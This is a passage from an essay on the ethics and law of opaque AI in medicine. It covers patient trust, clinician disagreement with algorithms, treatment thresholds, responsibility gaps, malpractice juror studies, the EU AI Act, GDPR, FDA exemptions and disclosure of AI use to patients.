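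It is also debatable how much of an algorithm's reasoning a patient needs to understand to share in a decision. Durán and Jongsma think doctors have to explain what the suggested treatments would involve, not how the algorithm ranked them. Gerdes, in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare*, argues that rigorous validation can help meet the need for explanation. A man with low-risk prostate cancer choosing between surgery and monitoring needs to know his chances and the likely side effects with each option. He can weigh these without knowing how a model combined his test results. He needs more information if he doubts the prediction itself, perhaps because he suspects the laboratory mixed up his sample, but even an opaque system can show him which results it used.

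A related objection is that patients cannot trust software as they trust a doctor, whom they expect to care what happens to them and to answer for what she does. Software, like a thermometer, can be reliable, but it has no goodwill toward them. When a doctor has chosen the system after seeing how it performs, the patient can trust her judgment about it, as he does when she sends his blood to a laboratory. The objection is stronger where no doctor takes part, because the patient then has to trust a company or a regulator he has never met.

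Véliz and colleagues worry about the opposite problem, that people trust algorithms too easily, and wonder whether being able to retrace a recommendation would protect clinicians from this. The evidence so far is discouraging. Heat maps barely helped the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment, and Abgrall and colleagues report that users may trust models too much when they are advertised as explainable.

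### When the clinician disagrees with the system

Two doctors who disagree about a scan can compare reasons. One may point out that the other has mistaken an old scar for a tumour, which settles the disagreement. A doctor who disagrees with an opaque system can't see its reasons, so she has only its track record to help her decide whether to defer to it.

*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a "peer model" for such cases, in which the clinician and the algorithm each give a probability for every possible diagnosis and someone combines them. If the doctor puts the chance of pneumonia at 20% and the system puts it at 80%, the simple average is 50%. Averaging assumes that both are equally reliable, which may not be true, and it can turn two confident opinions into an answer that neither supports.

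It helps to look at who is usually right when they disagree. Suppose a doctor and a system answer the same yes-or-no question in 1,000 cases:

| | System right | System wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 800 | 50 | 850 |
| Doctor wrong | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The doctor and the system disagree in 150 of 1,000 cases, and the system is right in 100 of those. A doctor who always keeps to her own view gets 850 cases right, and one who always defers gets 900. A doctor who could tell in which of the 150 disagreements to defer would get 950 right. Good reasons for the system's outputs could therefore add at most 50 correct decisions compared with always deferring. That gain is substantial and makes reasons worth having, but it does not show that deferring without them is unjustified, since a doctor who never defers gets the fewest cases right.

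A doctor can often do better than any fixed policy by ordering another test or examining the patient again. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026) considers several procedures for cases where time runs out, including a second physician's opinion and a decision shared with the patient. It warns against asking patients to choose between two authorities when they cannot assess either. The duty to act in the patient's interests remains with the clinician. According to the paper, the best procedure will depend on the clinical setting.

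### Explanation as a moral right

The arguments so far concern whether reasons would improve the decision, but a patient might have a right to reasons even if they would not. The usual justification is that people have an interest in directing what happens to them and in contesting decisions that go against them, and they can do neither without knowing the basis for a decision. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) criticizes work on human oversight for concentrating on the professional who uses the system. Ji thinks the central question is whether the person subject to the decision can understand, question and reshape it.

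This claim is strongest when one person loses so that others can gain. A patient who takes an effective medicine benefits even if no one knows how it works, but a patient denied the last intensive care bed because of an opaque score does not benefit from the scores being accurate overall. In a reply to London, *"Just" accuracy?* argues that procedural fairness requires explainability when AI helps to allocate medical resources. The same reasoning applies to an insurer's refusal to pay.

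People may need only a quite simple explanation to be able to object. If a Black patient whom the cost-based algorithm left out of a care programme had learned that her score predicted her spending, she could have replied that she was ill and that spending was the wrong measure. A list of the features in her score would have helped her little.

Opponents of this right argue that it holds AI to a standard doctors don't have to meet. Abgrall and colleagues observe that intensive care doctors decide whom to admit partly by intuition, with implicit biases, and nobody requires them to explain their decisions in full. Durán and Jongsma make a similar point about the explanations doctors give after the event. But if a patient who loses a bed is entitled to reasons, she is equally wronged when she gets none, whether a doctor or software made the decision. The comparison may therefore be a reason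 for hospitals to expect fuller explanations from doctors rather than to accept less from AI.

### Value judgments that accuracy cannot settle

In many decisions the answer depends partly on what the patient wants, though the arguments so far have assumed that there is a correct answer for a system to find. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* notes that most algorithms that recommend treatment choose the option expected to extend life the most, while a patient may prefer the least painful one. Véliz and colleagues imagine a system that recommends a course of chemotherapy. If neither doctor nor patient can see what the recommendation is based on, they can't tell whether it assumes that the patient would accept severe side effects for a few more months of life.

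Two physicians, James Weinstein and Ogan Gurel, give a real case in the L.A. Times. An AI symptom checker flagged a retired teacher's abnormal heart rhythm and favoured an invasive procedure. The teacher mainly wanted to avoid a long recovery and stay well enough to visit grandchildren, and medication with monitoring suited those aims better. The software's medical information was not wrong. (Weinstein works for Microsoft, which develops AI.)

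A value judgment is also present in a system that gives only a risk score, because somebody has to decide how high the risk must be before anyone acts. Let p be the probability that the patient is ill, B the benefit of treating someone who is ill, and H the harm of treating someone who is healthy. Compared with doing nothing, the average result of treatment is:

p × B − (1 − p) × H

Treatment is worthwhile when this is above zero, which happens when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H. Rearranging gives the rule:

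treat when p > H ÷ (H + B)

If the benefit (B) is nine times the harm (H), the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. A patient who dreads the side effects, or values the benefit less, might put B at only three times H, which makes her threshold 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 25%. The table counts H as one unit and shows the total for 100 patients who each have a 15% risk, of whom 15 are ill.

| | B is 9 times H | B is 3 times H |
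|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10% | 25% |
| Benefit to the 15 who are ill | 135 | 45 |
| Harm to the 85 who are healthy | 85 | 85 |
| Overall result of treating | +50 | −40 |
| Decision at 15% risk | Treat | Do not treat |

The 15% figure can be accurate in both columns. Further testing of the model would not show which column is right, because the columns differ only in what people care about.

Durán and Jongsma describe doctors who face this choice when an algorithm finds that a premature baby has a raised risk of late-onset sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once to be safe. Others would consider it safer to wait for the first symptom, because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. In terms of the rule, they disagree about H and B. Part of that disagreement is factual. If the infection can kill within hours, the benefit of treating now is larger,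 and the threshold should be lower, than if a doctor who waits can still treat it in time. Doctors who agree on those facts may still differ over how much risk of overtreatment is acceptable.

The rule can also be used in reverse to find the ratio of benefit to harm that a hospital's threshold implies. For a threshold of t, that ratio is (1 − t) ÷ t. If the invented sepsis alert's score of 0.30 is a true probability and every alert leads to antibiotics, the hospital is acting as if the benefit of treating a case were about 2.3 times the harm of an unnecessary dose. The staff who chose 0.30 to keep the number of alerts manageable may never have considered that ratio.

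Better prediction makes these value judgments matter less often. Suppose an improved model divides the 100 patients at 15% risk into 20 patients at 60% and 80 at just under 4%. Two people with treatment thresholds of 10% and 25% would both treat only the 20 at higher risk. They would still disagree about any patient whose risk fell between their thresholds.

Durán and Jongsma argue that the threat to patients' autonomy comes from a lack of choice, not from opacity, and they suggest that systems offer several treatments with the risks of each. This works when the system gives probabilities, because doctor and patient can then apply their own threshold. It works less well when developers train a system on doctors' past treatment choices and it returns a single recommendation. The output then includes those doctors' views about risk, which the patient cannot separate from the medical prediction.

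A personal threshold isn't always possible. When a hospital has too few beds, giving one to a patient means denying it to another, so someone has to set a common rule. Patients may also not know their own B and H. Ji points out that some experiences change what a person values, so a patient can't learn from a probability what living with the outcome would mean to her. A patient who has never had a stoma, a surgical opening that empties into a bag, may fear it far more or far less than people who live with one.

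### What a human adds to an accurate output

A doctor may know things about a patient that the system does not. Some of this knowledge changes the probability of an outcome, such as knowing that the patient often skips her tablets. The rest changes the benefit and harm of treatment, such as knowing that she cares for a disabled son and can't spend a month recovering. A hospital should test the first kind of knowledge by checking whether doctors' adjustments improve the predictions, because London warns in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overrate their own predictions and undervalue statistical methods. This test doesn't apply to the second kind, which isn't a prediction about the disease.

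A doctor can also give reasons and change her mind when the patient responds to them. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can help clinicians justify decisions they made with AI. A patient can now argue with a chatbot too. But the models that adopted wrong answers from a one-line hint show that a model can change its answer in response to a remark without weighing it.

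Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, make a broader case for human judgment. Their main examples are military, such as a targeting system that might correctly identify an enemy soldier as a lawful target but miss the features of the situation that make it wrong to shoot. They count compassion and mercy among the relevant virtues and think no set of rules can capture the judgment involved. They say medicine overlaps with the military in many of the relevant ways. A doctor might keep a dying man on a ventilator until his daughter's flight lands, even though the forecast of his death is accurate and the extra hours will not save him.

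Wood and Rebera infer that machines lack this ability because, if people could write it down as rules, developers could program it. The inference is too quick, because networks learned to recognise faces from examples even though nobody can write down complete rules for that either. Mercy can also be unfair. A family that speaks the doctor's language and knows how to ask may get the extra hours when another family does not.

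The argument about responsibility is harder to answer. A person can regret a decision, apologise for it and behave differently because of it. Durán and Jongsma add that a doctor's responsibility includes preventing harm, so she should be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and whether the input data are good enough. She can do this without understanding the algorithm, but not if the hospital gives her no time. Who is then responsible for any harm is partly a legal question.

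### When insisting on a human does harm

These human contributions help only the patients who receive human review. Suppose 1,000 people need screening and 100 of them are ill. Software alone can screen everyone and finds 85% of cases, while a service with human review finds 95% but has staff for only 400 people. The software finds 85 of the ill patients. The reviewed service finds 38, assuming that 40 of the 400 are ill, and would have to screen about 895 people to match the software. Requiring human review would therefore leave 47 more ill people undiagnosed, although those who were reviewed would get a test that misses fewer cases.

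Blackman's review finds a compelling case against autonomous opaque systems, but not against every unexplained system. The trial of autonomous eye exams for young people suggests that even the objection to autonomous systems is too sweeping. A specialist examines the patients whom the software flags before treating them, and most people would agree about the value of saving someone's sight. The justification for acting on the software's output therefore depends little on mercy or on an unusual threshold.

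Decisions to stop treatment are very different. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* considers AI that predicts whether further treatment could help a dying patient, and suggests that greater accuracy might make up for the lack of transparency. It also reports that many disputes with families arise because doctors are not open about what they expect, or about whether they are stopping treatment because it is futile or because resources are short. A more accurate forecast would help doctors explain what they expect, but a person would still have to tell the family whether the hospital wants the bed for someone else.

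Even when autonomous systems find more disease, a health service that gives poor or rural patients software and wealthier ones doctors may lose its reason to train and pay more doctors. That is a serious political risk, but a patient who is going blind this year cannot use a clinic that might open in five years. A health service can limit the damage by offering the software first and a clinician to anyone who asks, as long as the wait is short enough for patients to have a real choice.

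## Who answers for a harmful decision, and when the law requires a human

Even a well-tested system will sometimes harm a patient. Suppose the hypothetical sepsis alert fires for a man who has a fever after surgery but not sepsis. His doctor cannot see why he scored 0.37, but she follows the recommendation and orders antibiotics. He has no known allergies, but he has a severe reaction to the drug. Somebody owes him an explanation, and perhaps compensation, but the doctor, the hospital and the software company can each blame the others.

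### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that nobody can fairly be blamed for what some machines do. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control to act differently. For ordinary products, the instructions determine who had control. If someone burns down his house while using a candle properly, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. This division fails for learning machines because they take their rules from data, and some keep changing them during use, so neither the maker nor the user can predict what they will do.

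One of Matthias's examples is a neural network that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images. Its developers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer and accepted more false alarms in return. A healthy patient who is told he has cancer may suffer badly, yet the developers' choice was reasonable. Matthias rejects the remedy of having an expert check each diagnosis, because the system is meant for places that have no expert.

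The gap is narrower for the sepsis alert. The hospital could have known that about two in three alerts are false, even though nobody could have predicted that this man would trigger a false one. It chose the threshold of 0.30 and decided what staff should do after an alert, so it can answer for the error rate even if nobody can explain the individual error. The argument for a gap is stronger when a system keeps learning after release, because its error rate may change before anyone has measured it.

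*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines how people blame someone who had little control. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who takes the blame for an accident and so protects the reputation of the technology. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because their instruments wrongly indicated that there was too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and managers had left a recurring pipe problem unfixed for weeks, but early headlines blamed human error.

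In Elish's medical example, by contrast, the press blamed the computer when a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients overdoses in the 1980s. Elish points out that the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and that the machine's operators could not tell that it had malfunctioned. The doctor in the sepsis case is more exposed to blame than those operators were, because she could have examined the patient more thoroughly, her name is on the order, and the software worked as designed. She could easily become the "liability sink" that Lawton and colleagues describe. Elish writes about public perception, not legal liability, though she argues that such perceptions can enter official accident reports.

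### Tracking and tracing

*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) refers to an influential account of how much control people need over a system before they can fairly answer for it. On this account, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven published in 2018, a system is under meaningful human control if it meets two conditions, tracking and tracing.

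Tracking means that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation. The doctor gives antibiotics because the patient has an infection. If the alert responds to a fast heart rate whatever the cause, it will often be right, but it isn't tracking that reason. An image classifier has the same problem if it tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The reasons need not be the doctor's own. If a hospital deliberately accepts many false alarms to miss fewer cases, its alert may track the hospital's reasons quite well.

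Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system both understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold them to account for its effects. This can fail even when everyone is competent. The company's engineers may know the alert's limits but assume that doctors answer for its use. The doctor knows she will have to answer for her decision, but nobody has told her that only 32% of alerts are correct. The hospital could fix this by training her or by putting an informed safety officer in charge of the alert, even if nobody can explain why one patient scored 0.37.

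Meaningful human control in this sense differs from meaningful oversight, which concerns the person who reviews cases. Software can be under such control when nobody reviews individual outputs, provided someone understood the risks and chose to accept them. Control also doesn't guarantee good decisions. If an insurer's managers designed software to cut care short and it did so, it would meet both conditions.

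### The duty of candour

In England, healthcare providers have a legal duty of candour. After a serious safety incident, they must truthfully tell the patient what they know about what happened and apologise. Ibrahim and Hudson (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* that an opaque system can leave clinicians unable to do this properly.

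In a hypothetical case, a 58-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department tired and mildly confused. The triage software rates her low risk, so staff see other patients first, and hours later she goes into septic shock. A review finds that she took beta-blockers, which slow the heart, and that the software relied heavily on heart rate. Nobody can establish why it gave so little weight to her confusion, and the software company refuses to disclose how the model works.

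Doctors often can't explain why a patient got worse, and the duty of candour does not require them to know everything. Ibrahim and Hudson distinguish this ordinary uncertainty from "structural opacity", in which people have designed or bought a system that prevents anyone from finding out. They think a meaningful explanation would cover the main clinical features behind the output, the reasoning in medical terms, and the known error rates for similar patients. They conclude that using an uninterpretable system in high-risk care is presumptively wrong if it foreseeably prevents clinicians from justifying decisions to patients. They consider opacity trivial in software that predicts missed appointments.

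The example shows the harm of secrecy more clearly than the harm of complexity. The hospital could have made the company's cooperation a condition of purchase. If staff could rerun the model, they could re-enter the woman's record with a higher heart rate and see whether her score rose. The hospital can also honestly tell her that the software rated her low risk, that staff delayed her review because of it, and that her medication probably hid a warning sign.

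The demand for reasons in medical terms also carries a risk. A hospital could meet it with an explanation from SHAP or a language model that reads well but misrepresents how the system reached its score, and the patient could not tell. Saying "we do not know why it gave this score" is more candid than giving her a plausible reason that nobody has tested.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

The philosopher Maximilian Kiener denies that AI leaves a gap in responsibility. In *AI and Responsibility*, he argues that a person must answer for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if she did nothing wrong. He gives the example of a careful lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. The parents may demand an answer from the driver. He can reply briefly that he did his best and could not have prevented the death, but he may not dismiss it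 as nothing to do with him.

On this view, the doctor, the hospital and the developers may all have to answer to the man who reacted to the antibiotic, even if none of them knows how the model reached its score. Kiener accepts that having so many responsible people creates its own difficulties. In practice, each may wait for another to speak first.

Lang and colleagues disagree with Kiener about whether the gaps exist, but think people can fill them by choice. In their example, a radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant. An AI system that has proved more accurate than he is rates it as benign, so he defers to it, and the patient dies of cancer. They identify four duties that opacity makes hard or impossible to perform:

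- anticipating which patients the system will get wrong;
- explaining its output;
- answering for harm it has caused;
- preventing the same error from happening again.

They propose that developers take on the first and last, while hospitals and their clinicians take on the other two. Those who sell or use an opaque system know beforehand that no one will be able to explain some of its errors. Having accepted this, they would be wrong to refuse responsibility afterwards, even if no particular error is their fault. The proposal also keeps the radiologist from carrying the burden alone.

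Lang and colleagues overstate how helpless developers are, since a team can retrain a model on the cases it got wrong and test the new version without understanding every calculation. Their proposal still addresses a real problem, because patients shouldn't have to work out whose fault an error was before anyone will talk to them.

But accepting responsibility in advance has limits. *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?* argues that one can take on responsibility by declaring it, but only in the sense of having to answer for harm, not of deserving blame or punishment. A hospital can promise to investigate, explain and pay, but that promise doesn't make it guilty or excuse a doctor who overlooked an allergy in the notes. Many organisations will promise nothing. Doctronic's terms of service, for example, originally disclaimed liability for malpractice. When no one accepts responsibility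 voluntarily, the law has to decide who pays.

### Malpractice, whichever way the doctor decides

A malpractice plaintiff usually has to show that a clinician fell below the accepted standard of care and that this caused the harm. The plaintiff's lawyer can argue that a doctor who followed a wrong AI alert should have found the real cause of the patient's symptoms, or that a doctor who rejected a correct alert ignored a valid warning. If the system is opaque, the doctor has little to say in reply because she could not see the reasons for its output.

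Few courts have dealt with this problem, so researchers have tested it on mock jurors. Medicine@Brown (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people read about a radiologist sued for missing either bleeding in the brain or an abnormality in the chest. In the chest case, the patient died after a delay in treatment. Some participants read that the radiologist had worked without AI, some that an AI system had also missed the abnormality, and some that the AI had found it. The table shows the share who sided with the patient, using figures from 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025).

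| What jurors read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% | 64% |
| The AI also missed it | 50% | 65% |
| The AI also missed it, with its error rate | 34% | 56% |
| The AI found it | 73% | 79% |

Jurors were harsher on radiologists who had overruled a correct AI than on those who had made the same mistake as the AI, by 23 percentage points for the brain bleed and 14 for the lung cancer. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), the lead author, Michael Bernstein, calls this extra blame an "AI penalty". Radiologists who agreed with a wrong AI were not significantly better protected than those who used no AI.

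The error rate in the third row is the false omission rate, the share of the AI's negative results that are wrong. For the invented sepsis alert, it would be 5 in 860, or 0.6%. Jurors who were told the AI's false omission rate were more lenient towards the radiologist, at least in the brain-bleed case, where the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third. A hospital that measures how its systems perform therefore gives its doctors evidence for their defence.

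The AI penalty gives doctors a legal reason to follow AI even when they disagree with it. A radiologist who accepts a false flag may order an unnecessary scan, which seldom leads to a lawsuit, but one who rejects a correct flag may lose in court. This pressure adds to automation bias. The experiment did not include a doctor who injured someone by acting on a false alert, so it cannot show how jurors would judge the doctor in the sepsis example.

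A later experiment varied how many times the radiologist read the scan. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about an emergency patient with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI flagged the patient's brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist wrongly concluded that there was no bleeding. In one version he read the scan only after seeing the AI's result, and in the other he read it both before and after. According to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, nearly 75% of participants thought he had failed in his duty of care when he read the scan once, compared with 53% when he read it twice.

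Jurors gave the radiologist credit for the procedure in the second version, although he made the same mistake twice and the patient was therefore no better off. A hospital might adopt double reading to protect its doctors for this reason, although the trial by Everett and colleagues found no clear gain in accuracy when clinicians judged a case before seeing the AI's opinion. Both juror experiments used short written cases with far less detail than a courtroom trial would provide.

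### Hospitals and developers

Doctors are the easiest people to sue, but they often have little say in how they use a system. *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) describes a hypothetical clinic that reduces its doctors to checking a system's outputs and gives them more patients because checking is quick. A doctor there who approves a wrong output may bear more of the liability than her part in the decision warrants, which would shield the clinic that designed the workflow and the company that made the software.

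A hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence, and it can also be negligent itself, for example by buying an untested system, ignoring nurses who complain of too many alerts, or allowing only 40 seconds for each review. Records of who set the alert threshold and the staffing levels would show this, but a lawyer who focuses on the doctor may never ask for them.

Claims against developers are difficult partly because of opacity. Ibrahim and Hudson cite a legal analysis by Price, who argues that a black-box algorithm can hide whether an error came from careless use or from a defect in the software. The EU's new Product Liability Directive addresses this difficulty for products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, an injury and a link between them, but not that the manufacturer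 was negligent. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

The man who reacted to the antibiotic would struggle to prove a defect, since every alert system raises false alarms and this one may have raised them at the advertised rate. He would have a better case if the company had claimed that most alerts were correct. He would also have a better case if an update had made the alert worse, because manufacturers remain liable for defects in updates they control.

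Two of the directive's rules can help claimants when a manufacturer withholds evidence or its product is technically complex. If the claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. The company may then try to rebut that presumption, which may be difficult if it cannot explain its own model.

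The directive doesn't cover a doctor's negligent use of a sound product, or purely financial losses such as the bill that follows an insurer's refusal to pay. A hospital that substantially modifies a system could become liable as a manufacturer, which may affect hospitals that tune models on their own patients' data. In 2025, the EU dropped a companion proposal that would have made negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, so patients who sue doctors and hospitals for negligence still depend on national law.

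### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Liability law applies after someone has been hurt, while the EU's AI Act tries to prevent the harm by requiring human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

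A reviewer who lacks training or isn't allowed to overrule the system would fail this standard. It is much less clear whether a trained doctor with 40 seconds per alert would meet it. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or addresses whether the reviewer ever disagrees with the system, and Giorgetti and colleagues note that Article 14 doesn't explain in detail how to make oversight effective. A court could decide that "support" includes enough time.

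The two articles do not require prior review either. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the Act does require two people to confirm each result before anyone acts on it. It has no equivalent rule for medicine, so a hospital could comply by reviewing results later or monitoring the system's performance, if that amounted to effective oversight.

The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date covers uses that the Act lists by name, including emergency triage of patients and risk assessment for health insurance. The later one covers AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices that need approval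 from an outside body. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of these duties would not apply to them directly.

### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The rules are stricter for health data, which an organisation can use for solely automated decisions only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

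Under guidelines that European data protection authorities finalised in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 merely by having an employee approve each output. The guidelines require the human involvement to be more than a token gesture, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and the bank made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Under SCHUFA's argument, neither company would have had to give her a proper answer, since the agency did not make the decision and the bank did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

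The same reasoning could apply when a company scores patients and a hospital uses the scores to choose who gets extra care. If staff almost always follow the score, the company may be making the decision, even if someone at the hospital formally approves it. This would not describe doctors who dismiss two in three sepsis alerts, but it might describe doctors who confirm 130 of 140. The court set no percentage, and its case was about credit, so it is uncertain how far the ruling applies to clinical care. Much would depend on records of how often staff depart from the score, which a patient is unlikely to have.

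### The US exemption for software a doctor can check

In the US, whether the FDA regulates decision-support software depends partly on whether a human can review its recommendations. Under a 2016 statute, such software for health professionals is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support or provide recommendations to a professional. The company must also intend the professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

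The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software that gave one recommendation instead of a list of options generally did not qualify. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software for urgent decisions generally still falls outside the exemption, because a clinician has too little time to review the basis for its recommendations. For this reason, a sepsis alert would normally remain a device even if its formula were public.

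An opaque model has difficulty meeting the fourth condition, but a language model that cites guidelines might appear to meet it. The doctor can read the guidelines and decide whether they support the recommendation, even if the model did not use them to produce it. This check is useful only if she has the relevant facts about the patient.

The exemption depends on what the company intends the software to allow, not on what happens in a clinic. A product can qualify because it lets doctors check its recommendations, and remain exempt even if the doctors in a particular hospital have no time to do so. If the software fails the test, the FDA regulates it as a device, but the FDA can authorise a device that works without a clinician reading its results, as it did with the eye-screening system IDx-DR.

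## What patients should be told and may refuse

Patients can rarely use the rules on human oversight themselves, because those rules bind companies, hospitals and clinicians. Scholars and lawmakers have proposed giving patients four rights: to know that AI was used in their care, to have its role explained, to have a human reconsider the decision, and to refuse AI altogether.

| Right | What it protects | What it costs |
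|---|---|---|
| To know about the AI | Her chance to ask questions and report errors | Little per notice, but patients may ignore notices about dozens of tools |
| To an explanation | Her chance to spot a wrong fact or an unsuitable measure | Staff time and access to the model; an unfaithful explanation could mislead her |
| To human reconsideration | Her chance to reverse a wrong decision | A reviewer's time, and sometimes delay |
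| To refuse AI | Her own preferences about who or what assesses her | A parallel service without AI, and possibly less accurate care |

Patients cannot ask for an explanation of software they have never heard of, so the other three rights depend on knowing about the AI. But patients who know about it may still be unable to exercise those rights. For example, a hospital could easily mention its sepsis alert on the admission form and still have no way to let one patient opt out.

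### Informed consent and a clinician's tools

Doctors have to tell patients about a treatment's material benefits, risks and alternatives before it begins. US states define "material" differently, according to *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare*. Some define it as what a reasonable physician would disclose, and others as what a reasonable patient would consider significant.

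Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asks how US courts would apply these tests to AI. He imagines a man with prostate cancer whose doctor recommends surgery over monitoring. She explains the operation and its risks at length, but doesn't mention that she based her advice on software that analysed his age, tumour size and health record.

Cohen thinks a doctor would probably not be liable for failing to tell a patient that she had used an AI system. Her advice also draws on half-remembered lectures, journal articles and her last 30 patients, and the law does not expect her to list them. One objection compares an opaque system to a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers. The doctor can't explain the answers of either, and a patient would certainly want to know if she had consulted the toy. Cohen replies that she has no reason to think the toy works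 but may have good evidence that the software does, as she has for aspirin.

It would follow that doctors should disclose AI only when such evidence is missing. How often they would have to disclose it depends on what counts as evidence. Doctors could stay silent about all 1,357 devices in Lunde's survey if FDA authorisation is enough, but about only three of them if the evidence has to come from a study of patient outcomes.

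Cohen also considers cases that favour disclosure. In *Perna v. Pirozzi*, a New Jersey court found a breach of consent when someone other than the agreed surgeon operated. A doctor who automatically adopts an AI system's diagnosis has arguably made a similar substitution. In a Utah case, a child died after being moved on a ventilator that failed and that was in the hospital only for a sales demonstration. The appeals court held that a hospital should obtain consent before using unfamiliar equipment. This rule might extend to AI that a hospital has not tested on its own patients, though few courts have followed the ruling.

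Cohen expects most claims to fail. He thinks they have a better chance when the system is very opaque, dominates the decision or is used to cut costs, or when a doctor falsely denies using AI after a patient asks. The law professor Sara Gerke gave a similar account in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), adding that there is still little case law.

### Whether silence is wrong

Hatherley (2024) argues in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* that clinicians have no moral duty to tell patients when they use it. He limits his claim to software that supports a clinician's decision and does not change after release. The legal question is separate, because a doctor may have a moral duty to tell patients things that the law lets her leave out.

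Some writers argue that doctors should tell patients when they use AI because it can be biased or fail in a new hospital. Hatherley answers that a hospital should not use a tool that is too risky, and that asking patients to accept the risk shifts responsibility from the hospital to them. He adds that doctors do not warn patients about their own biases. Others argue that the use of AI is material to consent because many patients would decide differently if they knew about it. Hatherley replies that patients' preferences alone can't create a duty to disclose, or a gay doctor in a homophobic society would have to disclose his sexuality.

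Another argument is that values built into the software, such as a preference for longer life over better quality of life, may threaten patients' autonomy. Hatherley sees little threat if the clinician knows about these values and discusses the options with the patient. But clinicians often don't know about them, including what a sepsis threshold implies about benefit and harm.

Hatherley's best point is that a notice cannot make an unsafe tool safe, and may help its owner avoid blame. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* raises a related problem with hospital consent forms, which patients rarely read or understand and can refuse only by going without care at that clinic. Still, if a hospital has already bought a bad tool, the principle that it should have bought a better one does not help its patients. Hatherley also lists heat maps among the safeguards that can help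 clinicians notice errors, but they barely helped in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment.

A duty to answer questions truthfully would not be enough because, as *AI-Enhanced Healthcare* points out, a patient who dislikes AI may not think to ask whether anyone has used it. *Race in the Machine* argues that people of colour have a particular claim to be told, because the technology probably encodes the unequal care they have received. But when the cost-based algorithm ranked Black patients too low, a notice that mentioned only "AI" would not have told them that it predicted spending.

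### Matching the notice to the risk

Michelle Mello, Danton Char and Sonnet Xu proposed a middle course in *JAMA* in 2025. In their abstract, reproduced in Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025), they accept that many patients would think differently about care if they knew AI had guided it. But they oppose telling patients about every tool, partly because of information overload.

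In *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, Mello sets out for healthcare staff two questions a hospital would ask about each tool: how great the risk of physical harm is, allowing for the chance that someone catches an error, and whether the patient can use the information, either by opting out or by behaving differently.

| | Patient can do little with the information | Patient can act on it |
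|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Neither notice nor consent | Notice |
| High risk | Notice | Consent |

Patients should be told when AI has drafted an email from their doctor, because a patient who knows this may question something odd in it. Similarly, a daughter who knows that AI summarised her mother's nursing notes may check the summary for omissions.

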